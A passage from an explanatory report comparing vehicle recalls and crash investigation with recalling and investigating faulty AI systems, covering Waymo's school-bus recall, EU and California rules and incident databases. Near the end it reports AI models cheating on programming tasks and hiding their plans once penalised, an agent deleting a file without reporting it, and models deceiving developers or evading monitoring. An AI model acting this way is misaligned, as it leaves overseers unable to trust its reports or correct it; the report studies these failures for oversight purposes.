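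Recalls are weakest where they rely on owners to take their cars to a dealer. For physical repairs in the United States, estimates of the average completion rate (the share of recalled vehicles that receive the remedy) have generally been between about 65 and 75 percent. Rates tend to be lower for older cars, whose owners have often moved or bought the car second-hand, so the recall letter may never reach them. Manufacturers recalled more than 29 million vehicles in 2024, about 22 million of them for physical repairs. At a completion rate of 70 percent, between six and seven million of the vehicles needing physical repairs would keep their defects.

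### Recalls by software update

Manufacturers can now correct many faults by sending new software over the car's own internet connection. Raviv counts five such recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024, when they covered nearly a quarter of all recalled vehicles. Because the owner usually has to do little or nothing, the completion rate is probably much higher than for physical repairs.

A manufacturer may also send updates unrelated to safety, so somebody has to decide which updates are recalls. If an update corrects an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must notify NHTSA and post letters to the owners, even when every car already has the new software. In 2021 NHTSA was investigating a series of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?* (Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, 2024) describes how Tesla updated the software without telling the agency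 or the owners, and how NHTSA reminded the company that the law required it to start a recall by notifying both. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long complained that the word "recall" is outdated for software.

He has a point about the word, since nobody has to bring anything back. But if a fix isn't called a recall, the public may not learn that there was a fault. Astvansh and colleagues found that companies and agencies use many other terms for similar actions. Boeing, for example, issued a "service bulletin" after crashes of its 737 Max aircraft. Officials at Canada's food inspection agency told the researchers that businesses avoid the word "recall" because it sounds bad, and that this could lead consumers to underestimate the danger. An AI developer that quietly replaces a faulty version has the same reason to call the replacement an improvement.

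A high completion rate can also give a false impression of success. If a fraction *c* of vehicles receive a remedy, and the remedy removes a fraction *e* of the risk from the fault, the recall removes *c* × *e* of that risk. If dealers fit 70 percent of the cars with a replacement part that almost never cracks, the recall removes almost 70 percent of the risk. An update that reaches every car but prevents only half of the failures removes 50 percent. A manufacturer can read *c* from its own computers, but it has to watch the cars for some time to estimate *e*.

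### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers generally have to wait until the arm retracts. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that one incident, which it knew about from the news (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing elsewhere.

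NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes failed to keep waiting for school buses. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstacle to the bus and drove on to clear the way. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the update.

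Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to correct it without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November.

Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations. In one of them, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who wrote that five of the violations came after Waymo reassured the district about its updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the new software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars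 off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided to file one on 2 December, after looking at figures that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company was proud of its record with pedestrians but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

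Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo, so there were no other owners to notify by letter. Every vehicle had received the new software more than three weeks earlier, so the filing changed nothing in the cars. But it gave the public an account of the fault and committed Waymo to a date by which the fault was supposed to be gone.

### Incidents after the remedy

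The incidents continued. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions one on 1 December, before Waymo had filed the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating another, from the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop, correctly, for a bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

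The December recall could not have prevented that incident, because the update corrected a car's tendency to clear the way for a bus, and this car moved because a person had given it a wrong answer. Waymo could have responded by training its assistants better, showing them clearer video, or no longer letting one person's answer overrule a flashing stop sign. A recall that defines the fault narrowly can fix that fault while cars keep passing school buses for other reasons.

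On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The agency is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that compares the agency's filing with press reports, says Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. NHTSA's public summary omits the total number of incidents because the agency treats it as confidential.

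The fix could have worked fairly well even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the fleet drove perhaps 18 million miles in that time. It drove roughly 135 million more from then until the end of June 2026. If the update had cut the rate of incidents per mile by 80 percent, about 60 percent of the incidents would still have come after it. Violations per stopped school bus would be a better measure. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the figures needed to calculate it, but they are not public.

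Waymo's reply is encouraging but limited. Schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car receives a citation only if somebody catches it. A lack of citations means more in districts where buses have cameras to record drivers who ignore their stop arms, as the bus in the January incident did. NHTSA could also reasonably decide that an 80 percent improvement is not enough when the people at risk are children.

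### Stopping, and staying stopped

Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals resembled the one over school buses. Rivers reports that the cars could fail to stay stopped after an officer's signal.

In both recalls, a car stopped when it should and then started again too soon. NHTSA lists the two faults as separate defects, and their causes may be unrelated. But an engineer who found two brake hoses cracking in similar ways would want to inspect the others. NHTSA could likewise ask Waymo to test every situation in which a car has to wait for someone else to let it proceed, such as a worker holding a stop sign at roadworks. American recall law is better at correcting a fault that has already appeared than at finding related ones.

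### What counts as recalling an AI system

A recall of an AI system can be defined by its purpose, as any action that stops people from using a faulty system, temporarily or permanently, and so prevents the harm it might do. This definition suits software, which nobody has to physically collect, and it covers several early cases.

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for researchers trained on 48 million pieces of scientific writing. Users found that it produced false papers and an encyclopaedia entry about bears in space, and Meta closed the public version after three days. In spring 2023 the image generator Midjourney ended its free trials after people used it to make realistic fake pictures of public figures. It also blocked some words in prompts, including "arrested". At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians'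 personal data, partly because of a data breach and because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, until it had given users more information about their data and more control over it.

None of these is much like a car recall. Meta closed Galactica's website, but people could still download the weights it had published. Midjourney's paying customers kept the same model with a longer list of forbidden words. The Italian case comes closest, since a regulator named a fault and OpenAI corrected it before returning. But the correction changed how OpenAI handled data and left the model much as it was.

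If a recall is defined by its purpose, California's freeway ban also counts as one, while an update that corrects a car without interrupting its service fits the definition less well. It is better for anyone borrowing from road law to distinguish recall, which deals with copies already in use, from withdrawal, which stops further supply, though a company may have to do both.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also separates them. Under Article 3, a recall means getting an AI system back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. An earlier draft defined recall only as the return of the system to its provider, the Act's term for the company that puts it on the market. That definition would have made little sense for a model that never left the provider's servers. The Act treats correcting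 a system in place as a different measure, so Waymo's school bus recall would not be a recall under the Act.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the deployers. Article 79 lets national authorities demand the same within at most 15 working days, and act themselves if the provider does not. Article 82 lets them intervene even when a dangerous system follows all the rules. This power matters because nobody can write a rule for every fault in advance. In 2026, European lawmakers moved to postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

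Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

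The United States has no law on recalling AI models, but the government achieved something similar when its demand for an export licence led Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June 2026. The company restored them on 1 July. Few car recalls reach every vehicle as quickly as this one department's decision took every hosted copy out of use.

But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, whether or not it has a fault. The Commerce Department did not have to show that either model was defective, or approve a remedy before the models returned, so outsiders cannot conclude from their return that anyone had made them safer. The episode was closer to a suspension than a recall, and customers had no way to know how long it would last or what would end it. Customers would learn more under a recall law, because the regulator would have to name a fault and the developer would have to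 describe a correction.

### When is a model defective?

Important car parts count as defective if more than a trivial number of them fail. Every AI model would be defective by that standard, because all of them make some mistakes in important work. A regulator would need a comparison, like the one Waymo's safety board made with human drivers. It might compare a version with its predecessor, with competing models or with people who do the same job.

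A specific, repeatable fault also suits a recall better than unrelated errors do, because the developer can describe the correction and others can check it. The agent that deletes a company's customer records when it receives an ambiguous instruction is a good candidate. A regulator that heard of one such deletion could ask the developer for similar cases and for the number of ambiguous clean-up tasks the agent's copies had handled, much as NHTSA asked about stopped school buses. If the developer found that the version had deleted too much in one task out of 200, it could warn every deployer and immediately block the agent from deleting anything without approval, then retrain the model.

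Someone would still have to check that the retraining had worked. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer would need 6,000 trials without a failure, on instructions it had not used in the retraining, to show that the failure rate had fallen below one in 2,000.

### Copies on the developer's servers

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can replace it for everyone within hours. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found that it had started to flatter users and encourage bad ideas. The company restored the previous version within days. A carmaker cannot replace a faulty brake part in a million cars that quickly.

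Because corrections are so fast, developers can easily skip the notice. A driver can usually forget about a brake fault once it is repaired, but if a company's bookkeeping agent has misclassified payments for three months, those accounts stay wrong after the developer corrects the agent. Insecure code that a model wrote before an update also stays insecure. To look for this damage, deployers need to know which version was faulty, when it was in use and what kind of work it may have spoiled. They can't do so if the developer corrects the model silently, so the notice may prevent more harm for AI than it does for cars.

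Some hosted copies are also harder to reach than others. A business may have its own adjusted version of a model or use one through another company's cloud service. The original developer would have to tell those companies about the fault and find out whether they had dealt with it, so even hosted models may need completion reports.

### Open weights

A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version and ask download sites to remove the old one, but it has no equivalent of a state's register of car owners, so it does not know whom to notify. It also cannot calculate a completion rate, because nobody knows how many copies exist. People also modify open-weight models and publish them under new names, and a modified model may keep the original fault.

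How much this matters depends on the kind of fault. Someone whose downloaded model sometimes deletes the wrong files has good reason to replace it once they hear about the problem, just as a driver has good reason to get faulty brakes repaired. Publicity could therefore get many copies replaced, even without a register. But if the fault is that a certain phrase makes the model give instructions for a weapon, ordinary users lose nothing by keeping the old version, and the few who want the instructions would prefer it. They might even learn from a public recall notice which version to download.

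Regulators could still order companies that offer open-weight models as a service to replace a faulty version. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through these companies, and such an order could protect most of their customers. It would not stop a determined person with enough hardware from running the faulty version, so a recall cannot substitute for testing open-weight models for dangerous capabilities before release.

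### Correcting a fault that has no part number

A mechanic can replace a cracked hose, but a language model's tendency to misread certain instructions isn't located in one replaceable part, since it may depend on a great many of the model's parameters together. The developer can train the model further on examples of the right behaviour, add a filter that blocks certain actions, or remove a permission. Removing a permission is the most reliable of these, because the agent can't delete records through a system that rejects the command, but it also removes a function that some customers were paying for.

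Further training can create new faults. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also start refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Waymo's school bus fault came from an update that was presumably meant to make the cars drive better. OpenAI similarly explained that several changes to its model had each looked beneficial but may have combined to cause the flattery.

A developer can limit this danger by installing a correction in stages, as Waymo did over twelve days in November 2025. Some cars kept the old fault during those days, but a new fault would have shown up before it reached the whole fleet. The right speed depends on how bad the known fault is. A developer can block a dangerous function everywhere at once and take longer to retrain the model. Waymo likewise kept its cars off the freeways after an update for closed lanes failed within three days (Wilkins, 2026,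 *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

### Customers who want the old version

AI users may object to having a model replaced, whereas car owners rarely object to a free repair. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many people complained that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Many had grown fond of its manner, and some missed the warmth that critics considered part of the flattery problem. Motorists who hated the seat belt interlock persuaded Congress to ban it in 1974, and a regulator that recalled a popular AI model might face similar pressure.

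Businesses have a more practical objection. A company may have spent months testing its software with one version of a model, and a corrected version may format its answers differently or handle unusual invoices in a new way. If a hospital uses the model to sort urgent messages, switching it off without warning could do more harm than the fault. The developer could disable the dangerous function and keep the old version available to such customers for a short time while they test the new one. That would be easier to justify when the fault mainly endangers the customer, because a customer can accept a risk to its own accounts but has no right to accept one for strangers, such as children getting off a bus.

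## Learning from crashes and from AI incidents

A recall corrects a known fault, and finding a fault can take much longer than correcting it. Suppose drivers turning at a junction keep hitting cyclists. Someone has to notice each crash, and a police officer has to record it in a searchable form. An engineer compares the number of crashes with the number of cyclists who pass, visits the junction, and finds that parked vans hide cyclists from turning drivers. The city then bans parking near the corner, and somebody counts the crashes again to see whether the ban worked.

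The last step is easy to get wrong because cities tend to pick junctions that have just had a bad year. If a junction averages two crashes a year and happened to have five, it will probably have fewer next year even if the city changes nothing. A careful engineer therefore compares the junctions the city changed with similar ones it left alone.

A safety measure that works may still work less well in general use than in trials. Since 1986 the United States has required new cars to have a third brake light in the centre, above the other two. In earlier trials with taxis and company cars, the light prevented about half of the rear-end crashes it was meant to prevent. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in NHTSA's long-term evaluation, found that it reduced rear impacts by 4.3 percent once drivers had got used to it. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of crashes, but that explains only part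 of the gap. The light is so cheap that it was still worth requiring, but its real value would not have been known without the later evaluation.

### Counting deaths, miles and robotaxi crashes

Since 1975 NHTSA has run the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a database meant to include every crash on a US public road in which someone dies within 30 days. Researchers therefore don't have to worry that it contains only the crashes that made the news. State employees fill in a common form from police reports, death certificates, toxicology results, and licensing and registration records. To calculate a death rate, researchers also need the number of miles driven, which the Federal Highway Administration estimates from traffic counts that states collect with roadside sensors.

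Police reports contain little information about why a car's software did what it did. In 2021 NHTSA therefore ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or if an airbag opened. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of automated cars monthly, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000 or the automated car ran into something.

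Earlier versions of the reporting requirement gave companies one day to report the worst crashes. According to *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), NHTSA's request to continue collecting the reports, the agency often took several days to follow up anyway, and companies usually phoned it immediately about notable crashes. The agency also stopped requiring duplicate reports and monthly confirmations that nothing had happened. These cuts seem sensible because they saved thousands of hours of paperwork and lost little information.

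The more serious weakness is that companies don't have to report their mileage or, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges, even how many vehicles they run. One company may also report more crashes than another because its equipment detects them better. Waymo calculated that, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of its reported crashes changed no vehicle's speed by 1 mph or more. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential, including the two that another developer would most want to see, the software version and the written account of the crash. NHTSA's planned rule on automated driving may eventually help with the missing mileage and fleet data, since the Office of Management and Budget entry for it says it will include measures to track safety outcomes.

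The order also doesn't cover near misses, because a crash requires physical contact. Companies don't have to report a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone. NHTSA may investigate such events but has to learn of them some other way. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that in October the agency began evaluating a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which included links to three videos as evidence.

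### Investigators who do not assign blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates far fewer crashes than NHTSA counts, but in much more depth. It looks for the probable cause and does not decide who is liable. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company that helps investigators is less likely to have their conclusions used against it in court. The companies involved can join an investigation as parties and supply engineers and data. This gives them some influence, but investigators could hardly read a robotaxi's data without the companies' help.

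The first death involving Tesla's Autopilot shows how the NTSB can look beyond driver error to a car's design. In May 2016 a car on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, the highway patrol blamed the truck driver, and NHTSA concluded that Brown was also at fault because he could have seen the truck. NTSB investigators, helped by a Tesla engineer, found that Brown had used Autopilot for 37 and a half minutes of the journey, with his hands off the wheel for 37 of them. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's design had contributed to the crash by letting him do so.

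Even the NTSB could not fully explain the crash. One of its staff said the data proved that the car had not detected the truck, but not "why". But because the Board is independent, it can criticise other agencies, and in 2021 it publicly objected to NHTSA's willingness to let manufacturers define safety for themselves.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, when NHTSA opened an investigation. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) notes that the public first heard of the crash from the company's blog that day.

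That blog post, Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), says that the girl came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using a computer model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

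According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), its investigators are examining whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. They are also examining how Waymo's cars observe speed limits around schools and what this car did after the collision.

The NTSB published preliminary findings on 3 March, based on video from the car and a school security camera. NHTSA's opening summary had described a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the SUV as one of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. An engineer who read only the first account might design the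 system to allow for children emerging from behind double-parked vehicles, when it also needs to allow for children stepping out of an ordinary queue beside a school.

The NTSB also found that the speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but that a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would have covered in roughly two seconds. If a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount. Here it fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, because 15² is only 225. This doesn't prove that 15 mph would have prevented the crash, since Waymo's figures are rounded and a slower car would also have arrived at a different moment. But Waymo's comparison with a human driver apparently starts when the girl came into view, and by then the car's speed was already set.

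The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. In late November, Claims Journal mentioned both federal investigations without reporting a result. Ten months is not unusual for a thorough investigation, but Waymo has updated its software more than once in that time. The findings may therefore come after the version that hit the girl is off the road.

### Changing the rules after each crash

*The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes that regulators use simulations to learn from crashes faster. Automated cars record so much about their surroundings that a regulator could reconstruct a crash in a simulator, change the car's behaviour, and see what would have happened. NHTSA could then revise its safety standards after each crash. Companies already improve their software this way, but in 2021 NHTSA asked them to describe crashes in a text box on a PDF form.

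Fodouop argues that such a regulator would control crashes better than lawsuits do. Lawsuits made sense for human drivers, partly because the people involved knew more about a crash than any agency could. But the few lawsuits over automated driving that Fodouop lists had been settled, failed on a technicality or not yet been decided, so other companies had learned little from them. A regulator with access to the companies' data could learn the details directly. Fodouop adds that the regulator should be neither too strict nor too lax, because delaying cars that are safer than human drivers also leads to deaths.

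NHTSA could rerun the Santa Monica crash in a simulator with approach speeds from 10 to 17 mph and different gaps between the parked cars. But basing a standard on that crash alone would be a mistake. A rule that made every robotaxi crawl past every queue might lead other drivers to overtake dangerously, so NHTSA would also have to test it on thousands of ordinary journeys. The simulator would probably belong to the company under investigation, and someone would have to check it against real roads. NHTSA would also need many more software engineers, as Fodouop accepts. The phrase "after each crash" seems optimistic, because federal rules usually take years to write.

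In *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* (2024), the law professor Matthew Wansley describes how NHTSA can get around slow rulemaking by using crash reports to detect dangerous driving by software and treating it as a defect. Conventional standards test a vehicle under controlled conditions, but the dangers of driving software appear in situations nobody planned for. A company that knows the agency can demand a recall has a reason to correct its software early, even without a new standard.

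The case of Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer, supports this account. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that began in May 2026 after 16 reported crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for stationary ones. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct how they changed lanes and merged. Avride had argued that its incident rate per mile was falling, which may be true but is hard for outsiders to check.

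A threat of recall applies to one company at a time, but some problems affect the whole industry. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how automated cars behave. NHTSA seems to be following Wansley's approach for now and moving slowly towards something like Fodouop's standards.

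### Who reports AI incidents

No government records AI failures as thoroughly as the United States records fatal crashes. The best-known substitute is the AI Incident Database, which its founder, Sean McGregor (2021), modelled partly on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a case in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors group the reports by event and have catalogued well over a thousand incidents, mostly from news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that uses software to search the news.

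These databases are useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur, but much less so for finding out how often, because the number of reports is the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use and by the share of failures that people report. If reports triple in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used it three times as much, or journalists may have taken more interest. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a chatbot that insulted a celebrity than about an agent that deleted a small firm's records.

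Newer laws require the companies themselves to report. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must tell national authorities about serious incidents. The provider must then investigate, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. Lawmakers have postponed most high-risk duties, so it may be some time before this produces many reports. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying voluntary code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.

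California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: deaths or injuries from stolen or altered weights, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law generally defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

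| Scheme | Who reports | Which events | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | Named manufacturers and operators | Crashes with automation switched on | Five days, or monthly for lesser damage | No |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm | None | Yes, if someone submits them |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | No |
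| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Injury, catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Only deception |

Probably none of the AI reporting schemes would capture the case of the agent that deleted a company's customer records. Managing customer records is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and California would not require a report because nobody died. The model's developer might have to report the incident in Europe if the damage to property were serious enough, but only if the customer told the developer about it. The company could still submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but embarrassment makes that unlikely.

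### Exposure and near misses

None of these schemes collects data on exposure. Exposure is harder to define for AI than for cars, because a mile is a reasonable unit of driving, while a "task" could be translating a menu or moving a million dollars. A regulator would learn little from the number of conversations, and more from the number of times agents attempted a particular kind of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. Suppliers of agents can count these attempts automatically and report the totals without revealing what any customer was doing. A regulator could then see, for example, that one agent wrongly deleted data in one of every 2,000 attempted deletions and another in one of every 50,000.

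Aviation has a better model than the roads for learning from near misses. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others about mistakes that might have caused an accident. It removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report events that the authorities might never have noticed.

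An AI equivalent could take reports from engineers, customers and the people who approve agents' actions. Someone who stops an agent just before it deletes a customer's backups has seen almost everything an investigator would want to know, and the customer has not been harmed. Many near misses would not need a person to report them, because the software that blocks a forbidden action can also record the attempt. A higher count of blocked attempts can mean that an agent is behaving worse, but it can also mean that the company has installed better blocking software. If regulators punished every recorded attempt, companies would have a reason to stop recording them.

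### Investigating an agent's mistake

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that public incident reports leave out most of what an investigator needs. They distinguish three kinds of cause. Some lie in the system, such as its training data or design. Others come from its surroundings, such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The third kind is an error the agent makes while handling the task, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted. If an agent deletes a database, for example, the cause could be any of these or several together.

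To tell them apart, they want developers and deployers to keep three kinds of evidence: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. For the deleted customer records, the logs would include the employee's exact instruction, everything the agent read, and any reasoning it wrote before acting. Investigators would also need to know which permissions the agent had and whether the database had prompted for confirmation. Some of this is private, so it would have to go to investigators under confidentiality rules rather than straight into a public database.

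Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can put the same version in the same situation a thousand times, change one thing at a time, and count how often it deletes the records. If it does so in 30 percent of runs with the original instruction but almost never when the instruction mentions backups, they have learned what to correct, even if they can't explain what happens inside the model. When the NTSB investigated Joshua Brown's crash, it had only that one crash and a log. Repeating an AI incident requires the developer to keep old versions after withdrawing them, along with copies of whatever the agent could see. A log of the model's reasoning is not reliable evidence of why it acted, because its written explanation may not match what actually led to the action.

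### One lesson for every copy

When a teenager skids on ice and learns to brake earlier, other teenagers don't learn from it, and each year's new drivers repeat much the same mistakes. After a robotaxi makes a mistake, its owner can change the whole fleet's behaviour within weeks, and the developer of a hosted AI model can update it in hours. One well-investigated failure can therefore be far more useful than one ordinary crash. But the update has to work, and Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after every car had received a correction.

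Lessons from a crash also tend to stay within the company involved. Issues in Science and Technology calls this a "privatization of learning", in which competing companies train private software on private data. Waymo's collision outside a school happened in January, and by autumn NHTSA had received a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding past schools. Even if the complaint turns out to be wrong, Tesla should be able to learn from Waymo's collision without first hitting a child itself.

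Companies could share the situation that led to a failure without sharing their software. Waymo could publish a simulation of the Santa Monica queue, and other developers could test their own cars in it. An AI developer could turn the ambiguous clean-up instruction into a test for its competitors' agents. An independent body could hold some of the tests in reserve. There is a precedent for this kind of sharing, since regulators already make carmakers publish their defects in recall reports. Companies may object that they paid to learn from a failure and their rivals did not, but the public also bears the consequences of these failures.

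### When failures teach too little

To learn from failures, people must be able to see them, have enough of them to study, and recover from each one. Road crashes meet these conditions fairly well. By a rough calculation, if a correction halves the failure rate, a regulator comparing equal amounts of exposure needs about 23 failures before the correction and 12 after it to be 95 percent confident that the improvement was not luck. A busy city has that many crashes quickly, but a kind of failure that happens once a year would take decades to reach those numbers.

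Slow harms may never produce an event to report. Issues in Science and Technology describes how cars reshaped American cities during the twentieth century, spreading suburbs outwards and leaving passenger railways to decline. Crash databases did not record these changes. Similarly, accountants who let an AI agent check their books might gradually lose the ability to spot its errors. An incident database won't detect that, because each month would look much like the last. Researchers would have to measure people's skills before they start using the agent and later compare them with those of similar people who didn't use it, preferably before nearly everyone has it.

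Misconduct that a model hides is a different problem, because it may be frequent and still go unseen. Gray Swan's agent deleted another team's file and did not report it, but that happened in a test that people were watching. Training a model not to repeat a discovered failure, which is the usual response, can also make hidden failures harder to find. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it stopped mentioning them but kept cheating.

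Drivers also learn where the speed cameras are, but the police can still count crashes, whether or not anyone admits to speeding. For AI, the best substitute for a crash count is to examine a random sample of finished work closely enough to find misconduct missing from the logs. If inspectors choose the sample without regard to what the model or the company reports, they can estimate how much misconduct goes unreported. Keeping some methods of detecting cheating out of training also helps, because the model then can't learn to evade them. Neither precaution is reliable against a model that can predict when someone will inspect its work.

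Regulators may have no chance to apply the lesson of a single catastrophe. They can only learn from events that come before it, and SB 53's category for deceptive models is an attempt to collect some of them. A model's failed attempt to switch off its monitoring is a warning to its developer, comparable to a near miss in aviation. But warnings are useful only if smaller failures come first and have causes similar to the catastrophe's. Regulators can conclude little from an absence of warnings. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one is below 1 percent a year, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

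## Whose fault it is when developer, deployer, user and surroundings all contribute

Investigators can explain a failure without settling who should pay for it or who should prevent the next one. Both questions are difficult when several parties contributed, partly because "responsible" can mean at least four things. Suppose a delivery driver glances at a phone because the employer's app has sent an alert about a new order, and hits a cyclist who had been hidden by an overgrown hedge.

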